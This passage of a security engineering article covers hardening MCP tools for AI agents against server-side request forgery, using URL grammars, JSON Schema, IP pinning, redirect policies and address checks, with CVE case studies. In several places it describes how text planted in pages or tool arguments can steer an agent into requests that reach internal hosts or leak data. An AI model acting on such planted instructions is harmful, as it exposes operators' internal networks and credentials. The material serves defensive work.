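Poll's own remedies fit this reply. One is to reduce what the interface between the two systems can express, as parameterised queries do by fixing a query's structure before adding the user's data. Another is to stop passing data as plain strings, because you can't tell from a string's type what it contains or whether anyone has checked it. A program can instead convert a URL once into a dedicated type and make the function that sends requests accept only that type. If a programmer then passes an unchecked string, the compiler reports an error. Poll's lecture notes sum this up with the slogan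 "Parse, don't validate".

Researchers have begun to apply LangSec to agents. *CBCL* (2026) presents a language for messages between agents that follows LangSec principles. It also cites an argument by von Hippel and Miyazono that AI security is fundamentally a LangSec problem, with tool use among the main points of attack. That claim is convincing for tool calls, which have named fields and a schema, but less so for the text a model reads, because no grammar separates a planted instruction from an ordinary sentence. A recognizer therefore can't prevent a planted instruction from hijacking the model, though it can limit what the hijacked model can request.

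How well the reply works for SSRF depends on the tool. If a tool reads only a company's documentation, its language may contain a single host, and a recognizer can enforce that exactly. A tool that reads the public web has to accept almost any host name, and a name's owner can point it at a private address without changing the URL. The destination then depends on the time of the lookup as well as on the string, and no URL grammar can account for that.

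## Writing down what a tool accepts and refusing the rest

To recognize a tool's whole input, a developer first has to decide what the tool should accept. In *Curing the Vulnerable Parser*, Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues (2017) recommend the most restrictive definition that still serves the program's purpose, though they concede that the purpose can be hard to state completely. For a tool that retrieves pages, the narrowest definition may not include URLs.

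### A tool that began to fetch its argument

One of Mohiuddin's five reports was about a documentation-search server in JPMorgan's open-source repository. According to Stanciuc, one of the server's two content-fetching tools checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL the caller supplied. The AWS project that JPMorgan's team had copied never fetched the caller's URL. Mohiuddin rates the flaw medium severity.

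The AWS project was probably Amazon's documentation server, although Stanciuc's article doesn't identify it. J.P. Morgan's *Model Context Protocol*, a page on the bank's developer portal, describes a server that can search the documentation, read a page and find related content. The source code of AWS's server has the same three functions. Its related-content tool, `recommend`, takes the URL of a documentation page and puts it into a query to Amazon's recommendation service. That service's address is hard-coded, so the tool never connects to the URL the caller supplied.

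AWS's page-reading tool fetches a URL only if it starts with `docs.aws.amazon.com/` after the scheme and ends in `.html`. If JPMorgan started from this code, the unguarded tool was probably its version of `recommend`.

Both versions of such a tool could declare the same parameter, a string called `url`, so a reviewer who compared only the tool descriptions might see no difference. The risk appeared when the code began connecting to the URL instead of looking it up. The allowlist also belonged to one tool rather than to the function that sends requests, so another tool that used the function could send a request without running the check.

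Before writing a grammar, a developer can ask whether the tool needs to connect to the address it receives, and whether the server could find that address itself.

### Three input designs

| Design | Example argument | What full recognition guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `pg_4821` | The address comes from the server's own table | The tool can't open a page that isn't in the table |
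| URL on a named host | `https://docs.example.com/billing` | The first request is for a host name on the list | Links to other sites fail |
| Any public URL | `https://supplier.example/terms` | The URL is plain enough for the guard and the client to find the same host | Few links fail, but the destination still needs a separate check |

With identifiers, a search tool returns page titles, each with a short code such as `pg_4821`. The model passes one of the codes to a reading tool, and the server looks up the address. An attacker who controls the model can choose among the listed pages but can't add one. Poll's lecture notes explain why this is safe: data can cause harm only when a program parses or uses it, and here the server only compares the code with the keys in its table. The Model Context Protocol describes the same arrangement for things a server has to remember between calls, such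 as a shopping basket, and recommends codes with no internal structure, since structure invites parsing or guessing.

The protocol's guidance describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability", so a server with user accounts should check on every call that the caller may read the page. Someone also has to check the addresses that go into the table. Identifiers would not have made the stored URLs on DINUM's platform any safer, for example.

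Bishop Fox recommends an explicit allowlist of outbound domains for MCP servers, as well as checking the address that a name resolves to. With a tool limited to named hosts, the user can still paste in a link and the model can follow links within the documentation. An allowlist suits an assistant that answers questions about one product, but not one that compares suppliers.

Even for a tool that reads any public page, a grammar can exclude many URLs. It can require `https`, forbid user information, and limit the host to letters, digits, hyphens and at least one dot. If the text after the last dot must also start with a letter, the grammar excludes every numeric spelling of an IPv4 address, because all those spellings end in a number and even a hexadecimal number starts with the digit 0. International domain names still work in their ASCII form.

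This design still depends on checking the address that a name resolves to. That code is easy to get wrong, as in the December 2026 flaw that OffSeq recorded in mcp-fetch-server.

An organisation may need more than one of these designs. Building separate tools is better than giving every agent the one that accepts the widest range of inputs. An agent that only answers billing questions can have the identifier tool, and the few agents that need to read web pages can have the web-reading tool.

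### A worked grammar

Suppose a company has its documentation on three hosts, and its assistant needs a tool that reads pages from them. Augmented Backus–Naur Form (ABNF) is a grammar notation often used in internet standards. In ABNF, a slash between items means "or", `1*6` means one to six repetitions, and `%s` makes a quoted string case-sensitive.

```
url     = %s"https://" host path
host    = %s"docs.example.com" / %s"help.example.com" / %s"faq.example.com"
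path    = 1*6( "/" segment )
segment = 1*40( lower / DIGIT / "-" )
lower   = %x61-7A                        ; a to z
```

The grammar has no rule for user information, a port or a query string, so no accepted URL can contain any of them. It also limits URLs to 270 characters: 8 for the scheme and its punctuation, 16 for the longest host, and 246 for six 40-character segments with their slashes (6 × 41).

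Here is what happens to six ordinary inputs:

| Input | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com/billing/refunds` | Accept | Every character fits a rule, and the string ends after a complete segment |
| `http://docs.example.com/billing/refunds` | Refuse | The grammar needs an `s` after `http` |
| `https://ana@docs.example.com/billing/refunds` | Refuse | No listed host starts with `a` |
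| `https://docs.example.com:443/billing/refunds` | Refuse | A slash has to follow the host |
| `https://docs.example.com/billing/refunds#partial` | Refuse | `#` can't appear in a segment |
| `https://10.0.1.2/status` | Refuse | No listed host starts with `1` |

The fourth and fifth inputs are harmless, since port 443 is the default and a browser uses the text after `#` to scroll to part of a page without sending it to the server. The grammar still refuses both because it refuses anything its author didn't include, whether or not it is dangerous.

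The other spellings of `10.0.1.2` need no separate rules. The ninth character of an accepted URL is the first character of the host, and it must be `d`, `h` or `f`. All five spellings of that IPv4 address start with a digit, and an IPv6 literal starts with a square bracket, so recognition fails at the ninth character. Any numeric spelling discovered later will fail there too.

The grammar also rules out the disagreement behind the vLLM flaws. Accepted URLs use only 40 different characters: 26 letters, ten digits, the hyphen, the dot, the colon and the slash. Because these URLs can't contain a backslash or an `@`, the host can only end at the first slash after `https://` under both URL standards.

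### Keeping the guarantee until the request leaves

The grammar protects the tool only if the request comes from the text that the recognizer accepted. In outline, the tool could work like this:

```
1   function read_page(text):
2       match = GRAMMAR.match_whole(text)
3       if there is no match:
4           return refusal(which part failed, what the grammar expects)
5       page = DocPage(match.host, match.segments)
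6       return fetch(page)
7
8   function fetch(page):            // accepts only a DocPage
9       url = "https://" + page.host + "/" + join(page.segments, "/")
10      return http_get(url)         // does not follow redirects by itself
```

Line 2 has to match the whole string. Many regular-expression functions search for a match anywhere in the text, and a developer can easily call the wrong one. In Python, even a pattern that ends in `$` can match just before a final line break, so `re.fullmatch` is better than `re.search` or `re.match`. AWS's reading tool tests the beginning and the end of its URL separately. The first test fixes the host because it includes the slash after the hostname, but the text in between can be anything.

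Line 5 turns the text into an object, and nothing after it uses the original string. Bratus and colleagues call this arrangement the Recognizer pattern. A parser checks the raw input against the grammar, builds a typed object from it, and only then calls the rest of the program, which receives the object and has no access to the raw input. Poll (2018), in *Strings Considered Harmful*, adds that the type for a URL should ideally have separate fields for the protocol, domain and path. If the type merely wrapped the unparsed string, later code would still have to parse it.

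If every request has to go through line 8, a second tool can't skip the check the way JPMorgan's did. But JPMorgan's server uses Python, which doesn't enforce type annotations at runtime, so a Python developer needs a separate type checker or an explicit test at the start of `fetch`.

Line 9 rebuilds the URL from its parts. Poll lists string concatenation as a common cause of injection flaws, but concatenation is safe here because the grammar limits segments to letters, digits and hyphens. A tool with a looser grammar should use a library function that encodes special characters as it writes the URL. Bratus and colleagues call this the Unparser pattern. It does the reverse of the Recognizer, turning an object into text that follows an output grammar.

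The two patterns can also work together as a filter between systems, with the same grammar on both sides. Bratus and colleagues built such a filter for DNP3, a protocol for industrial control equipment, and compare it to a "syntactic firewall". An agent's gateway could filter tool calls the same way.

On line 4, the tool refuses a bad URL instead of trying to repair it. A repair can create the problem it was meant to remove, as with the file-path filter in Poll's lecture notes. Bratus and colleagues cite Internet Explorer 8, which tried to neutralise script attacks by rewriting suspicious parts of web pages but made some safe pages vulnerable.

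Rebuilding an accepted URL does not change it, whereas repairing a rejected one would. This grammar accepts only URLs already in canonical form, so line 9 produces exactly the text the caller sent. A developer can test that the output and input are identical, and a difference would mean that the code no longer matches the grammar.

### What a JSON Schema can enforce

MCP tools already publish a JSON Schema for their input, so it makes sense to put the grammar there. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of the format's next standard, defines a schema in LangSec's terms, as notation for the grammar of a language of JSON values, and a validator as a program that tests whether an input belongs to that language. The draft also forbids a schema's keywords from changing the input, which rules out silent repairs. Its editors don't want developers to adopt this early draft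 yet.

The current version, called 2020-12, has what the example needs. MCP's July 2026 revision lets tools use any of its keywords, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. The documentation tool could publish this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "url": {
      "type": "string",
      "maxLength": 270,
      "pattern": "^https://(docs|help|faq)\\.example\\.com(/[a-z0-9-]{1,40}){1,6}$"
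    }
  },
  "required": ["url"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `^` and `$` anchors are essential. Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022) point out in *JSON Schema Validation* that patterns are not anchored, so a match anywhere in the string is enough. In a test case from the Go project's source code, the pattern `a+` (one or more `a`s) accepts `xxaayy`. Without its anchors, the pattern above would accept a URL for any site if the query string contained a documentation URL.

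Another keyword, `format`, is usually not enforced, so a validator may accept a string that isn't a URI even if the schema says `"format": "uri"`. Under the 2020-12 rules, `format` is an annotation, a note for people and programs that read the schema. A validator may offer to check it but must leave the check off by default, and with the check on it may still accept every string. Wright and colleagues recommend that the application do such checks itself. Even a perfect check would do little to prevent SSRF, because `http://10.0.1.2/` is a valid URI.

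| Keyword | Effect on a URL argument |
|---|---|
| `type: string` | Rejects numbers and objects, but allows any characters, including the null character |
| `enum`, `const` | Accept only the exact values listed |
| `maxLength` | Limits the number of characters |
| `pattern` | Checks the text, but covers the whole string only with anchors |
| `format: uri` | Usually has no effect on validation |

A tool can often avoid the long pattern by taking two arguments, `site` and `page`. An `enum` limits `site` to `docs`, `help` and `faq`, and the server turns the choice into a host name. The schema gives the model its options, and callers never write a host name themselves.

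Some checks can't be written in a schema. The draft by Dusseault and colleagues states that a validation keyword must not accept or reject an input because of anything outside the schema and the input. A DNS answer is outside both, so a schema can't test which address a host name resolves to. A validator also returns only whether the input is valid, so the tool still has to split the URL into its parts itself. Two programs can also parse the JSON message containing the URL differently before either applies the schema.

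A published schema is enforced only if some program validates calls against it. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a gateway forwarded every call without checking its arguments, and the tool server validated them. A team with a similar setup could easily assume that the gateway was validating the arguments.

The schema can contain URLs, because its `$ref` keyword can point to another schema. Caldeira notes that implementations must not fetch external references automatically. A gateway that did would send requests to URLs that the tool's author chose, before any tool call.

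### When a regular expression is not enough

One regular expression is enough to check the example URLs. Some tools take arguments that can nest to any depth, such as a search filter with brackets inside brackets, and checking those arguments requires a parser with a stack.

Parser tools are meant for such formats. Hammer, a library by several of the LangSec researchers, uses parser combinators, which are functions that join small parsers into larger ones. Written in that style, though not in Hammer's own syntax, the URL grammar would look like this:

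```
host    = choice("docs.example.com", "help.example.com", "faq.example.com")
segment = repeat(1 to 40, lower_digit_or_hyphen)
path    = repeat(1 to 6, sequence("/", segment))
url     = sequence("https://", host, path, end_of_input)
```

The code is the grammar, so a reviewer can compare it line by line with the ABNF. It also builds the parsed object as it recognizes the text, which avoids a second parser. `end_of_input` rejects trailing text, as the final anchor does in a regular expression. Hammer has versions for C, C++, Python, Ruby, Java and .NET. It is mainly for binary formats and would be more than a single URL argument needs.

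Bratus and colleagues tried the approach on DNP3, a protocol with a record of vulnerable implementations. A DNP3 message header has four single-bit flags, and only some combinations are legal. One later field may appear in responses but not in requests. Their parser lists the legal combinations and discards everything else before any other code runs. They had to define the protocol's syntax more precisely than its standard did. Developers who write a grammar for a tool can expect to do the same, because they have to settle cases the tool's description leaves open.

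A parser generated from a grammar can still be unsafe if the format is complicated. ASN.1, a standard for describing message formats, was supposed to let tools generate correct code. A keyword search by Bratus and colleagues found 95 CVE entries related to ASN.1.

They also counted 850 entries for XML and 96 for JSON. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the formats, since XML is older and the count doesn't adjust for how much software uses each. Still, 216 of the XML entries, more than twice the JSON total, involved external entities, which can make a parser fetch other documents while it is reading the first. That breaks the rule of full recognition before action and is another route to SSRF.

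### When the grammar refuses something useful

Two of the five URLs that the example grammar refused would have led to the right page. A model can correct such a URL only if the refusal identifies the problem.

Caldeira's demonstration shows how a specific error message can help an agent correct a rejected call. An agent had to transfer $12,500 through a banking tool that requires an approval code above $10,000. One version of the tool stated this rule only in its description, and the other enforced it with a schema. The agent left the code out of its first call to each version. The version without the schema returned "transfer rejected", and the agent did not try to correct the call. The version with the schema returned an error naming the missing field, and the agent added the code from the user's prompt and succeeded on its second attempt.

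This was one scripted case. Caldeira withheld the code from the first call because a capable model often includes it straight away. The demonstration therefore shows that the mechanism works, but doesn't measure how often agents recover from refusals. The correction is usually easier for a URL, since a model that reads "remove the port" only has to delete four characters. Caldeira recommends limiting retries and forbidding agents from repeating an identical call.

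A detailed refusal message reveals little. The tool refuses before it looks up any name or opens any connection, so the message can't show which internal machines exist.

Some refusals have no workaround. If the French documentation is available only at addresses ending in `?lang=fr`, the model can't express the request within the grammar. The developer should then extend the language on purpose:

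```
url   = %s"https://" host path [ query ]
query = %s"?lang=" 2lower
```

This accepts any two-letter language code and no other query. It adds eight characters to the maximum length, so the schema has to change as well.

Grammars also go out of date. The company may add a fourth host or start using dots in its paths, and the tool will then refuse real pages. These refusals appear in the logs, but the team can find most gaps earlier by checking every address in the site's page index against the grammar each night and reporting any that fail.

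The greater danger is that when legitimate calls start to fail, someone will hurriedly replace three host names with a rule that accepts everything under `example.com`. That rule would also admit internal host names and forgotten test sites that nobody had decided to include. Teams whose pages change every day may do better with identifiers, because the program that indexes the site can update the table without anyone editing a grammar.

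### When an allowed host is the problem

A grammar can guarantee which host the tool requests, but not that the host is harmless. Bratus and colleagues give an extreme example from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, where an investment fund called the DAO accepted programs as contracts. The program that emptied the fund was valid and passed every input check. A URL is much simpler than a program, but requesting one may still do more than return a page. If a link on an allowed host cancels an order or starts a job, an attacker who steers the agent can trigger that action with a valid URL. The list of allowed hosts should therefore contain only those that serve published pages, or the grammar should restrict the path to the part of a site that serves them.

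Hosts where strangers can publish create other risks. If the company's help site includes a public forum, someone can post instructions for the model there, and the tool will fetch them from an approved address. An attacker could also have the agent write private data into the path of a request, where the example grammar allows up to 240 characters. On the company's own documentation site, only its administrators would see that request, but on a shared hosting service the attacker may be able to read the visitor log. Identifiers nearly prevent this leak, because the model can only choose among pages that already exist.

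Finally, an allowed host can reply with a redirect to an address the grammar would refuse, so line 10 of the example turns off automatic redirects.

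## Checking the destination actually reached

With a strict grammar, the guard and the client find the same host in a URL. That host is usually a name, so which machine receives the request depends on the DNS answer and any redirects. Syed lists DNS rebinding and redirect chains as the ways to bypass a guard that only blocks the metadata service's address. The URL is valid in both cases, so the tool also has to check where each connection goes.

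### The gap between the check and the connection

If a public name always points to a private address, a guard can catch it by looking up the name and checking the result. This check can miss DNS rebinding, in which the name's owner changes the address after the lookup.

| Moment | What happens | Address behind the name |
|---|---|---|
| Check | The guard looks up `pages.attacker.example` and approves it | A public address |
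| Gap | The attacker's DNS server switches to a new answer | `10.0.1.2` |
| Use | The HTTP client looks up the name again and connects | `10.0.1.2` |

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The guard's check was correct when it approved the name but out of date by the time the client connected. Caching doesn't reliably prevent this, because every DNS answer includes the number of seconds a resolver may reuse it, and the domain's owner can set that number to zero.

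In a fetch tool, the gap between checking an address and connecting to it usually lasts a fraction of a second, but elsewhere it can last for months. ContextForge, IBM's open-source MCP gateway, lets users register a web API as a tool. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on CVE-2026-18905, the gateway checked the API's address only at registration and reused the stored URL for every later call. A user with few privileges could register a harmless host name and later change its DNS record. The flaw has a severity of 7.7 and affects versions up to 1.0.6.

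ContextForge's developers already knew about a shorter gap in the same product. In source code comments reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3684*, they warn that the HTTP client resolves the name again after the check. In one part of the gateway, two checks and the client each looked up the name, so an attacker's DNS server had three chances to give a different answer. The developers describe this as a "known limitation" that can be fixed by connecting to the address that passed the check.

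### IP pinning step by step

That remedy is IP pinning. The tool resolves the name once, tests the result and connects to the same address:

```
1   function pinned_get(target):            // the parts of an accepted URL
2       addresses = resolve(target.host)    // one lookup, IPv4 and IPv6
3       if addresses is empty:
4           return "refused"
5       for each address in addresses:
6           if not permitted(address):      // a numeric test
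7               return "refused"
8       connection = connect(addresses, target.port)
9       start TLS, checking the certificate against target.host
10      send the request with target.host in the Host header
11      return the reply                    // does not follow redirects
```

Line 2 has to look up both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, because a name can have both, and many clients try both and keep whichever connects first. If the guard tests only the IPv4 addresses, the client may connect to an untested IPv6 address.

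A single answer can contain several addresses of each kind, as it often does for large sites, so an attacker can also put a private address next to a public one. Lines 5 to 7 refuse the whole request if any address fails. The tool could instead discard the addresses that fail, which is just as safe if line 8 uses only the ones that remain. Refusing is simpler, and a public website has little reason to publish a private address.

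Line 8 receives numeric addresses, so the client doesn't need another DNS lookup. If the first address doesn't respond, the client can try the next one from the same list.

Lines 9 and 10 still need the host name. One server may host hundreds of sites and use the name to choose the right page and certificate. With TLS, the encryption behind `https`, the client also checks that the server's certificate was issued for that name. If a developer pins by replacing the name in the URL with the address, the client will expect a certificate for the address, which most sites don't have. The developer may then be tempted to switch off certificate checks, which would let anyone on the network path impersonate the site. Kodem's *CVE-2026-53708* instead recommends a custom transport or resolver, which changes where the client connects but keeps the original name in the Host header.

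The client can also do the lookup itself and let the guard test the address just before the connection opens. The client then handles names and certificates as usual. Docker's *Fetch Tool*, the documentation for a web page reader, describes a check "at dial time". Wessels and colleagues report that the PHP framework Symfony has an optional client that tests the resolved address in a similar way. Syed's draft requires the check at connection time, and both methods meet that requirement because the client connects to the address that passed the test.

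Wessels and colleagues call pinning the only reliable defence an application can apply itself that protects local resources without unduly restricting the feature. A complete allowlist is also robust, but a tool limited to one can't read the whole web. WordPress's function for safe requests checked for internal addresses but did not pin the result, so the researchers were able to bypass the check with DNS rebinding. When they reported this, WordPress closed the report as a duplicate of one from 2017.

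A tool that accepts only `https` URLs is less exposed to rebinding, even without pinning. The internal machine has no valid certificate for the attacker's host name, so the client normally stops before sending the request. The metadata services of the large clouds use plain `http`, so the tool can't query them either. But the client still opens a connection to an internal machine, which can reveal open ports, so requiring `https` is a useful addition to pinning, not a replacement for it.

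### Requests that skip the pinned path

Pinning protects only the requests that go through the pinned code. By version 1.0.8, ContextForge's developers had added pinning to every outgoing path except the one that called other agents. Like vLLM's maintainers, they had fixed the functions they were looking at but missed another that did the same job. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on CVE-2026-77822 rates the remaining flaw 8.2, partly because the gateway returned the internal service's full reply to the caller. Version 1.0.9 fixes it.

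A tool may also hand the URL to a program that does its own lookups. GitHub's *GHSA-h6gw-8f77-mmmp* describes a `web_fetch` tool that checked a URL once and then passed it unchanged to a headless browser, which runs a page's scripts without opening a window. The browser resolved the name again. Pinning the IP address for the first page would not be enough, because a page can load images and scripts from other hosts and send the browser to a new address without an HTTP redirect.

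Proxies cause a similar problem because the client usually sends the proxy a host name, and the proxy does the lookup. The agent OpenClaw used pinning, but according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-22181 OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.2*, attackers could bypass it on machines where environment variables named a proxy. Many companies set those variables on every machine, so a guard that passed its tests on a developer's laptop could fail once installed. Docker's tool can also send requests through a proxy that its address check does not cover but, according to its documentation, only for host names that Docker owns.

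### The other attack called DNS rebinding

Advisories use the same name for an attack in which a browser sends requests to an MCP server on the user's own computer. Browsers normally stop a script on one website from reading another site's replies, and they tell sites apart by scheme, host name and port. Suppose a developer running a local MCP server opens a malicious page. The page's owner then changes the DNS answer for the page's host name to the loopback address. Because the host name is still the same, the browser lets the script call the MCP server and read its replies.

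Pinning in a fetch tool doesn't stop this attack, which doesn't use one. The MCP server has to reject the call based on its headers. Browsers put the host name in the Host header and, on many requests, the page's site in the Origin header. Changing the DNS answer doesn't change either header. An issue report on GitHub quotes MCP's rule that servers must validate the Origin header on all incoming connections.

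Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not restrict hosts or origins by default. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49089 · Google · Mcp Toolbox For Databases* (2026) rates the flaw, CVE-2026-11624, 9.4 out of 10. Version 0.25.0 added a setting for permitted hosts alongside the existing one for permitted origins. Both accept everything unless the operator changes them, so that existing installations keep working, and the server prints a warning when it starts. OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* lists 0.25.0 as fixed, so a scanner that compares version numbers would pass a server whose owner upgraded but never changed the settings.

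According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026), the second flaw was that one part of Toolbox still sent a fixed header that lets scripts from any website read the reply. It affected users of an older connection method from the 2024 version of MCP, and Google removed the header in version 1.2.0. GitLab also classifies this flaw as DNS rebinding, although a page doesn't need rebinding to read a reply with such a header.

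### How a redirect got past Google's sanitised inputs

MCP Toolbox also had a flaw in the requests it sends. Operators can use it to turn a web API into tools for an agent. Google's *HTTP* documentation shows that the operator writes the API's base URL into a configuration file, along with fixed headers that may contain an API key. The model supplies values such as part of the path. This looks safe because the model never writes a host name.

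MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) describes what went wrong in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 (CVE-2026-14540, severity 8.0). Toolbox did sanitise the values it received. The attack worked anyway:

1. An attacker supplies a crafted path value, either directly or through text that the model reads.
2. Toolbox sanitises the value, adds it to the base URL and sends the request to the operator's chosen host.
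3. The path leads to an open redirect on that host, which replies with an address the attacker chose.
4. Toolbox's HTTP client follows the redirect, possibly to a machine on the internal network.

Toolbox is written in Go, whose standard HTTP client follows up to ten redirects by default. A developer can give the client a function called `CheckRedirect`, which runs before each redirect and can stop it. Toolbox's developers had not supplied one, and nothing else checked the new destination's IP address.

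More sanitising would not have helped. In version 1.3.0, published on 21 May 2026, Google (2026) fixed two input-handling flaws that let a path value escape the base path in the same HTTP tool, but the redirect flaw remained in that version and the next. Mohiuddin found the redirect flaw, and Google published its CVE record on 31 July. In an assessment attached to the record, the US government found no exploitation at that time but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

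OSV's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) identifies the fix as pull request 3448 in Toolbox's repository. It lists two missing controls, a redirect policy and a check on the destination address, and a complete repair needs both. If the client only had a redirect policy that compares host names, a permitted name could still resolve to a private address. An address check alone would block requests to internal machines, but the client could still follow a redirect to any public site, perhaps taking the operator's headers with it. OSV lists 1.4.0 as the fixed version, but MITRE lists it as affected, so operators should install a later version even if a scanner reports 1.4.0 as fixed.

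A related flaw in Toolbox shows why the headers matter. One of its health-record tools read results a page at a time and accepted the next page's address as an argument. According to OSV's entry on CVE-2026-16481 (2026), the tool attached an access token to every request, whatever the host. An attacker could supply the address of their own server and collect the token. The address could also come from a previous reply, since APIs that split results into pages usually include a link to the next one. Such a link works much like a redirect, but no redirect policy applies to it because it is in the body of the reply.

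### Refusing redirects or checking each one

Pinning an address doesn't solve the redirect problem. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on Langflow, a program for building agent workflows, reports that one component checked the first host name and pinned its address, but then let the HTTP client follow redirects without checking where they led. A request to the loopback address failed when made directly but succeeded through a redirect from a public page.

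A developer can have the tool refuse every redirect, hand each one back to the caller, or follow it after a new check.

| Policy | What it breaks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Short links, moved pages and services that redirect to a newer path or another server | A second HTTP client in the same program may keep its default and follow redirects |
| Hand back to the caller | Callers that can't make a second request. Others need an extra call per redirect | The second call must go through the same guard |
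| Check and follow | Chains that pass through a forbidden host, and requests that need the same credentials on two hosts | The client may repeat only part of the check, or send credentials to the new host |

ContextForge stopped following redirects in version 1.0.2, which IBM announced as a breaking change. The migration guide, *SSRF Redirect Protection*, lists what may fail, including health checks, streaming connections that a load balancer redirects, and calls to other agents. Administrators can't exempt individual tools, but registering the final address fixes most cases.

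Blocking redirects suits a gateway with pre-registered destinations, but the guide overstates the protection when it claims that this prevents exploitation even if DNS rebinding gets past the first check. Rebinding doesn't need a redirect, and CVE-2026-18905, a rebinding flaw, affected versions up to 1.0.6, well after IBM had blocked redirects.

A tool that reads the public web would often fail if it rejected every redirect, since many sites redirect from `http` to `https` or from one form of their name to another. The patch *fix(security): disable automatic redirects in http_request tool* makes the tool return redirects to the caller instead. Before the patch, the tool's guard checked only the first URL, so a permitted domain could redirect the tool to an internal host. Now an agent has to make another tool call to follow the redirect, and the guard checks that request in full. A gateway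 in front of the tool can also inspect the new URL, which it couldn't do if the tool followed the redirect itself.

Checking each redirect and following it is faster but needs more code. The `Location` header may contain only a path, so the tool must first combine it with the current URL. It then parses the result with the same grammar, looks up the host, tests every address and pins the connection. It should also limit the number of redirects and refuse redirects from `https` to `http`.

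Credentials need a separate rule. When a redirect leads to another host, Docker's tool removes every header the operator configured. The documentation notes that the standard library removes only a few, such as `Authorization` and `Cookie`, so an API key in a header not on that list would otherwise go to the new host.

Wessels and colleagues accept either refusing redirects or repeating the check on each one. Four of the PHP candidates they examined changed how redirects were handled, all by turning them off. Refusing is the better default because it is easier to get right. A web-reading tool can return redirects to the model, and following them automatically makes sense only if the extra calls become a burden.

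### Which addresses count as public

Pinning guarantees that the tool connects to the address it tested, but the test can still be wrong. The `permitted` function on line 6 determines which addresses a tool may reach, and a list of forbidden ranges written from memory is likely to be incomplete. For example, the three private IPv4 ranges do not include `100.64.0.0/10`, which internet providers use between themselves and their customers. That range also contains Alibaba Cloud's metadata service.

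It is better to start from an official source. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which coordinates IP addresses worldwide, keeps one registry of special-purpose ranges for IPv4 and another for IPv6. Each has a column that shows whether a range is globally reachable. A tool for the open web can then accept an address only if it is globally reachable:

| Range | Purpose | Globally reachable |
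|---|---|---|
| `10.0.0.0/8` | Private networks | No |
| `100.64.0.0/10` | Shared by providers and their customers | No |
| `192.0.2.0/24` | Examples in documentation | No |
| `fc00::/7` | Private networks in IPv6 | No |
| `64:ff9b::/96` | NAT64, which embeds an IPv4 address | Yes |

The last row shows why the tool must extract an embedded IPv4 address before it consults the registries. A NAT64 address counts as globally reachable even when the IPv4 address inside it is private. The registries also leave out multicast addresses, which identify groups of machines, so the tool needs a separate rule to refuse them.

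For IPv6, the rule can be an allowlist. IANA assigns ordinary public IPv6 addresses only from `2000::/3`, an eighth of the address space, so a tool can require an address in that block and then exclude the special ranges inside it. IPv4 has no such block, and ordinary IPv4 addresses don't appear in the special-purpose registry, so the tool has to treat an address as public if no entry rules it out. After the tool refuses the special ranges and multicast, about 86% of all IPv4 addresses remain. The rule is therefore still a blocklist for IPv4, but it is much better than a list of spellings because it compares numbers and covers a fixed set of ranges that IANA maintains.

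An official list also can't include an organisation's own arrangements. Some universities and older companies use public addresses for internal machines. Microsoft's Azure cloud provides services to its virtual machines at `168.63.129.16`, which looks like any other public address. Wessels and colleagues make the same objection to lists of forbidden addresses in general, because a developer may not know where the application will run. The operator does know, or can find out, so the tool should have a setting for extra ranges:

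```
1  function permitted(address):
2      if address embeds an IPv4 address:
3          address = the embedded IPv4 address
4      if address is multicast or not globally reachable:
5          return false
6      if address is in OPERATOR_RANGES:
7          return false
8      return true
```

`OPERATOR_RANGES` should include the organisation's own public addresses if machines at those addresses trust requests from inside the network. Somebody also has to update it when the network changes. If they forget a range, the tool keeps working without an error but permits more than it should.

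Tools for internal services need a different rule. Docker's tool can reach private addresses if the operator turns on a setting, which the documentation strongly recommends combining with a list of permitted hosts. Anthropic has a proxy that connects Claude to MCP servers inside a private network, and it rejects any server whose address is not private. An organisation that needs access to both the public web and its internal network can use a separate tool for each, so that no single tool can reach both.

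### Recognizing each answer as it arrives

A fetch tool can't recognize its whole input in one step, as LangSec advises, because the DNS answer and the redirect don't exist yet when the call arrives. It can recognize each of them in turn:

| Input | Who supplies it | What the tool recognizes | What it may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL argument | The model or another caller | A URL in the tool's grammar | Look up the host |
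| DNS answer | The domain's owner | A list of permitted addresses | Connect to one of them |
| Redirect, or link to a next page | The web server that replied | A URL in the same grammar | Start again with a new lookup |

Full recognition works better for IP addresses than for URLs. There are 2³² IPv4 addresses, each a fixed-length number with one meaning. A recognizer can therefore match a set of them exactly, and two programs can agree on what an address means far more easily than on what a URL means.

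Checking the address doesn't cover everything that happens after the connection opens. The tool checks an IP address, but routers, VPNs and address translation determine which machine receives the traffic. A public address may belong to a relay that forwards requests into the company's network, and no test of the address would reveal the relay. The address also doesn't show whether the tool should send a credential there. The attacker's server in Toolbox's health-records flaw could have had an ordinary public address, which would have passed every test in `permitted`.

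## Placing the check in the model, the tool server, the gateway or the network

The program that opens a connection is the best place to check where the connection goes. But an organisation that runs dozens of third-party tools often can't change those programs, and may not know which HTTP client each one uses. It can still add checks before a call reaches the tool server or after the request leaves the server.

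| Place | What it sees | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The user's request, the conversation and the tool descriptions | Nothing reliably, though it may decline to make a call |
| Gateway | The caller, the tool and the arguments | Which calls reach the tool server, and in what form |
| Tool server | The arguments, each DNS answer and each redirect | Where its own requests go |
| Network | The destination of each connection that leaves the machine | Which other machines the tool server can reach |

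### A warning in the tool description

The model has the best view of what the user asked for. It also reads every tool's description, so a developer can add a warning there without changing any code. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, automated this with a system called SpellSmith:

1. It reads a tool's name, description and input schema, and estimates which arguments could carry hostile input into a sensitive operation.
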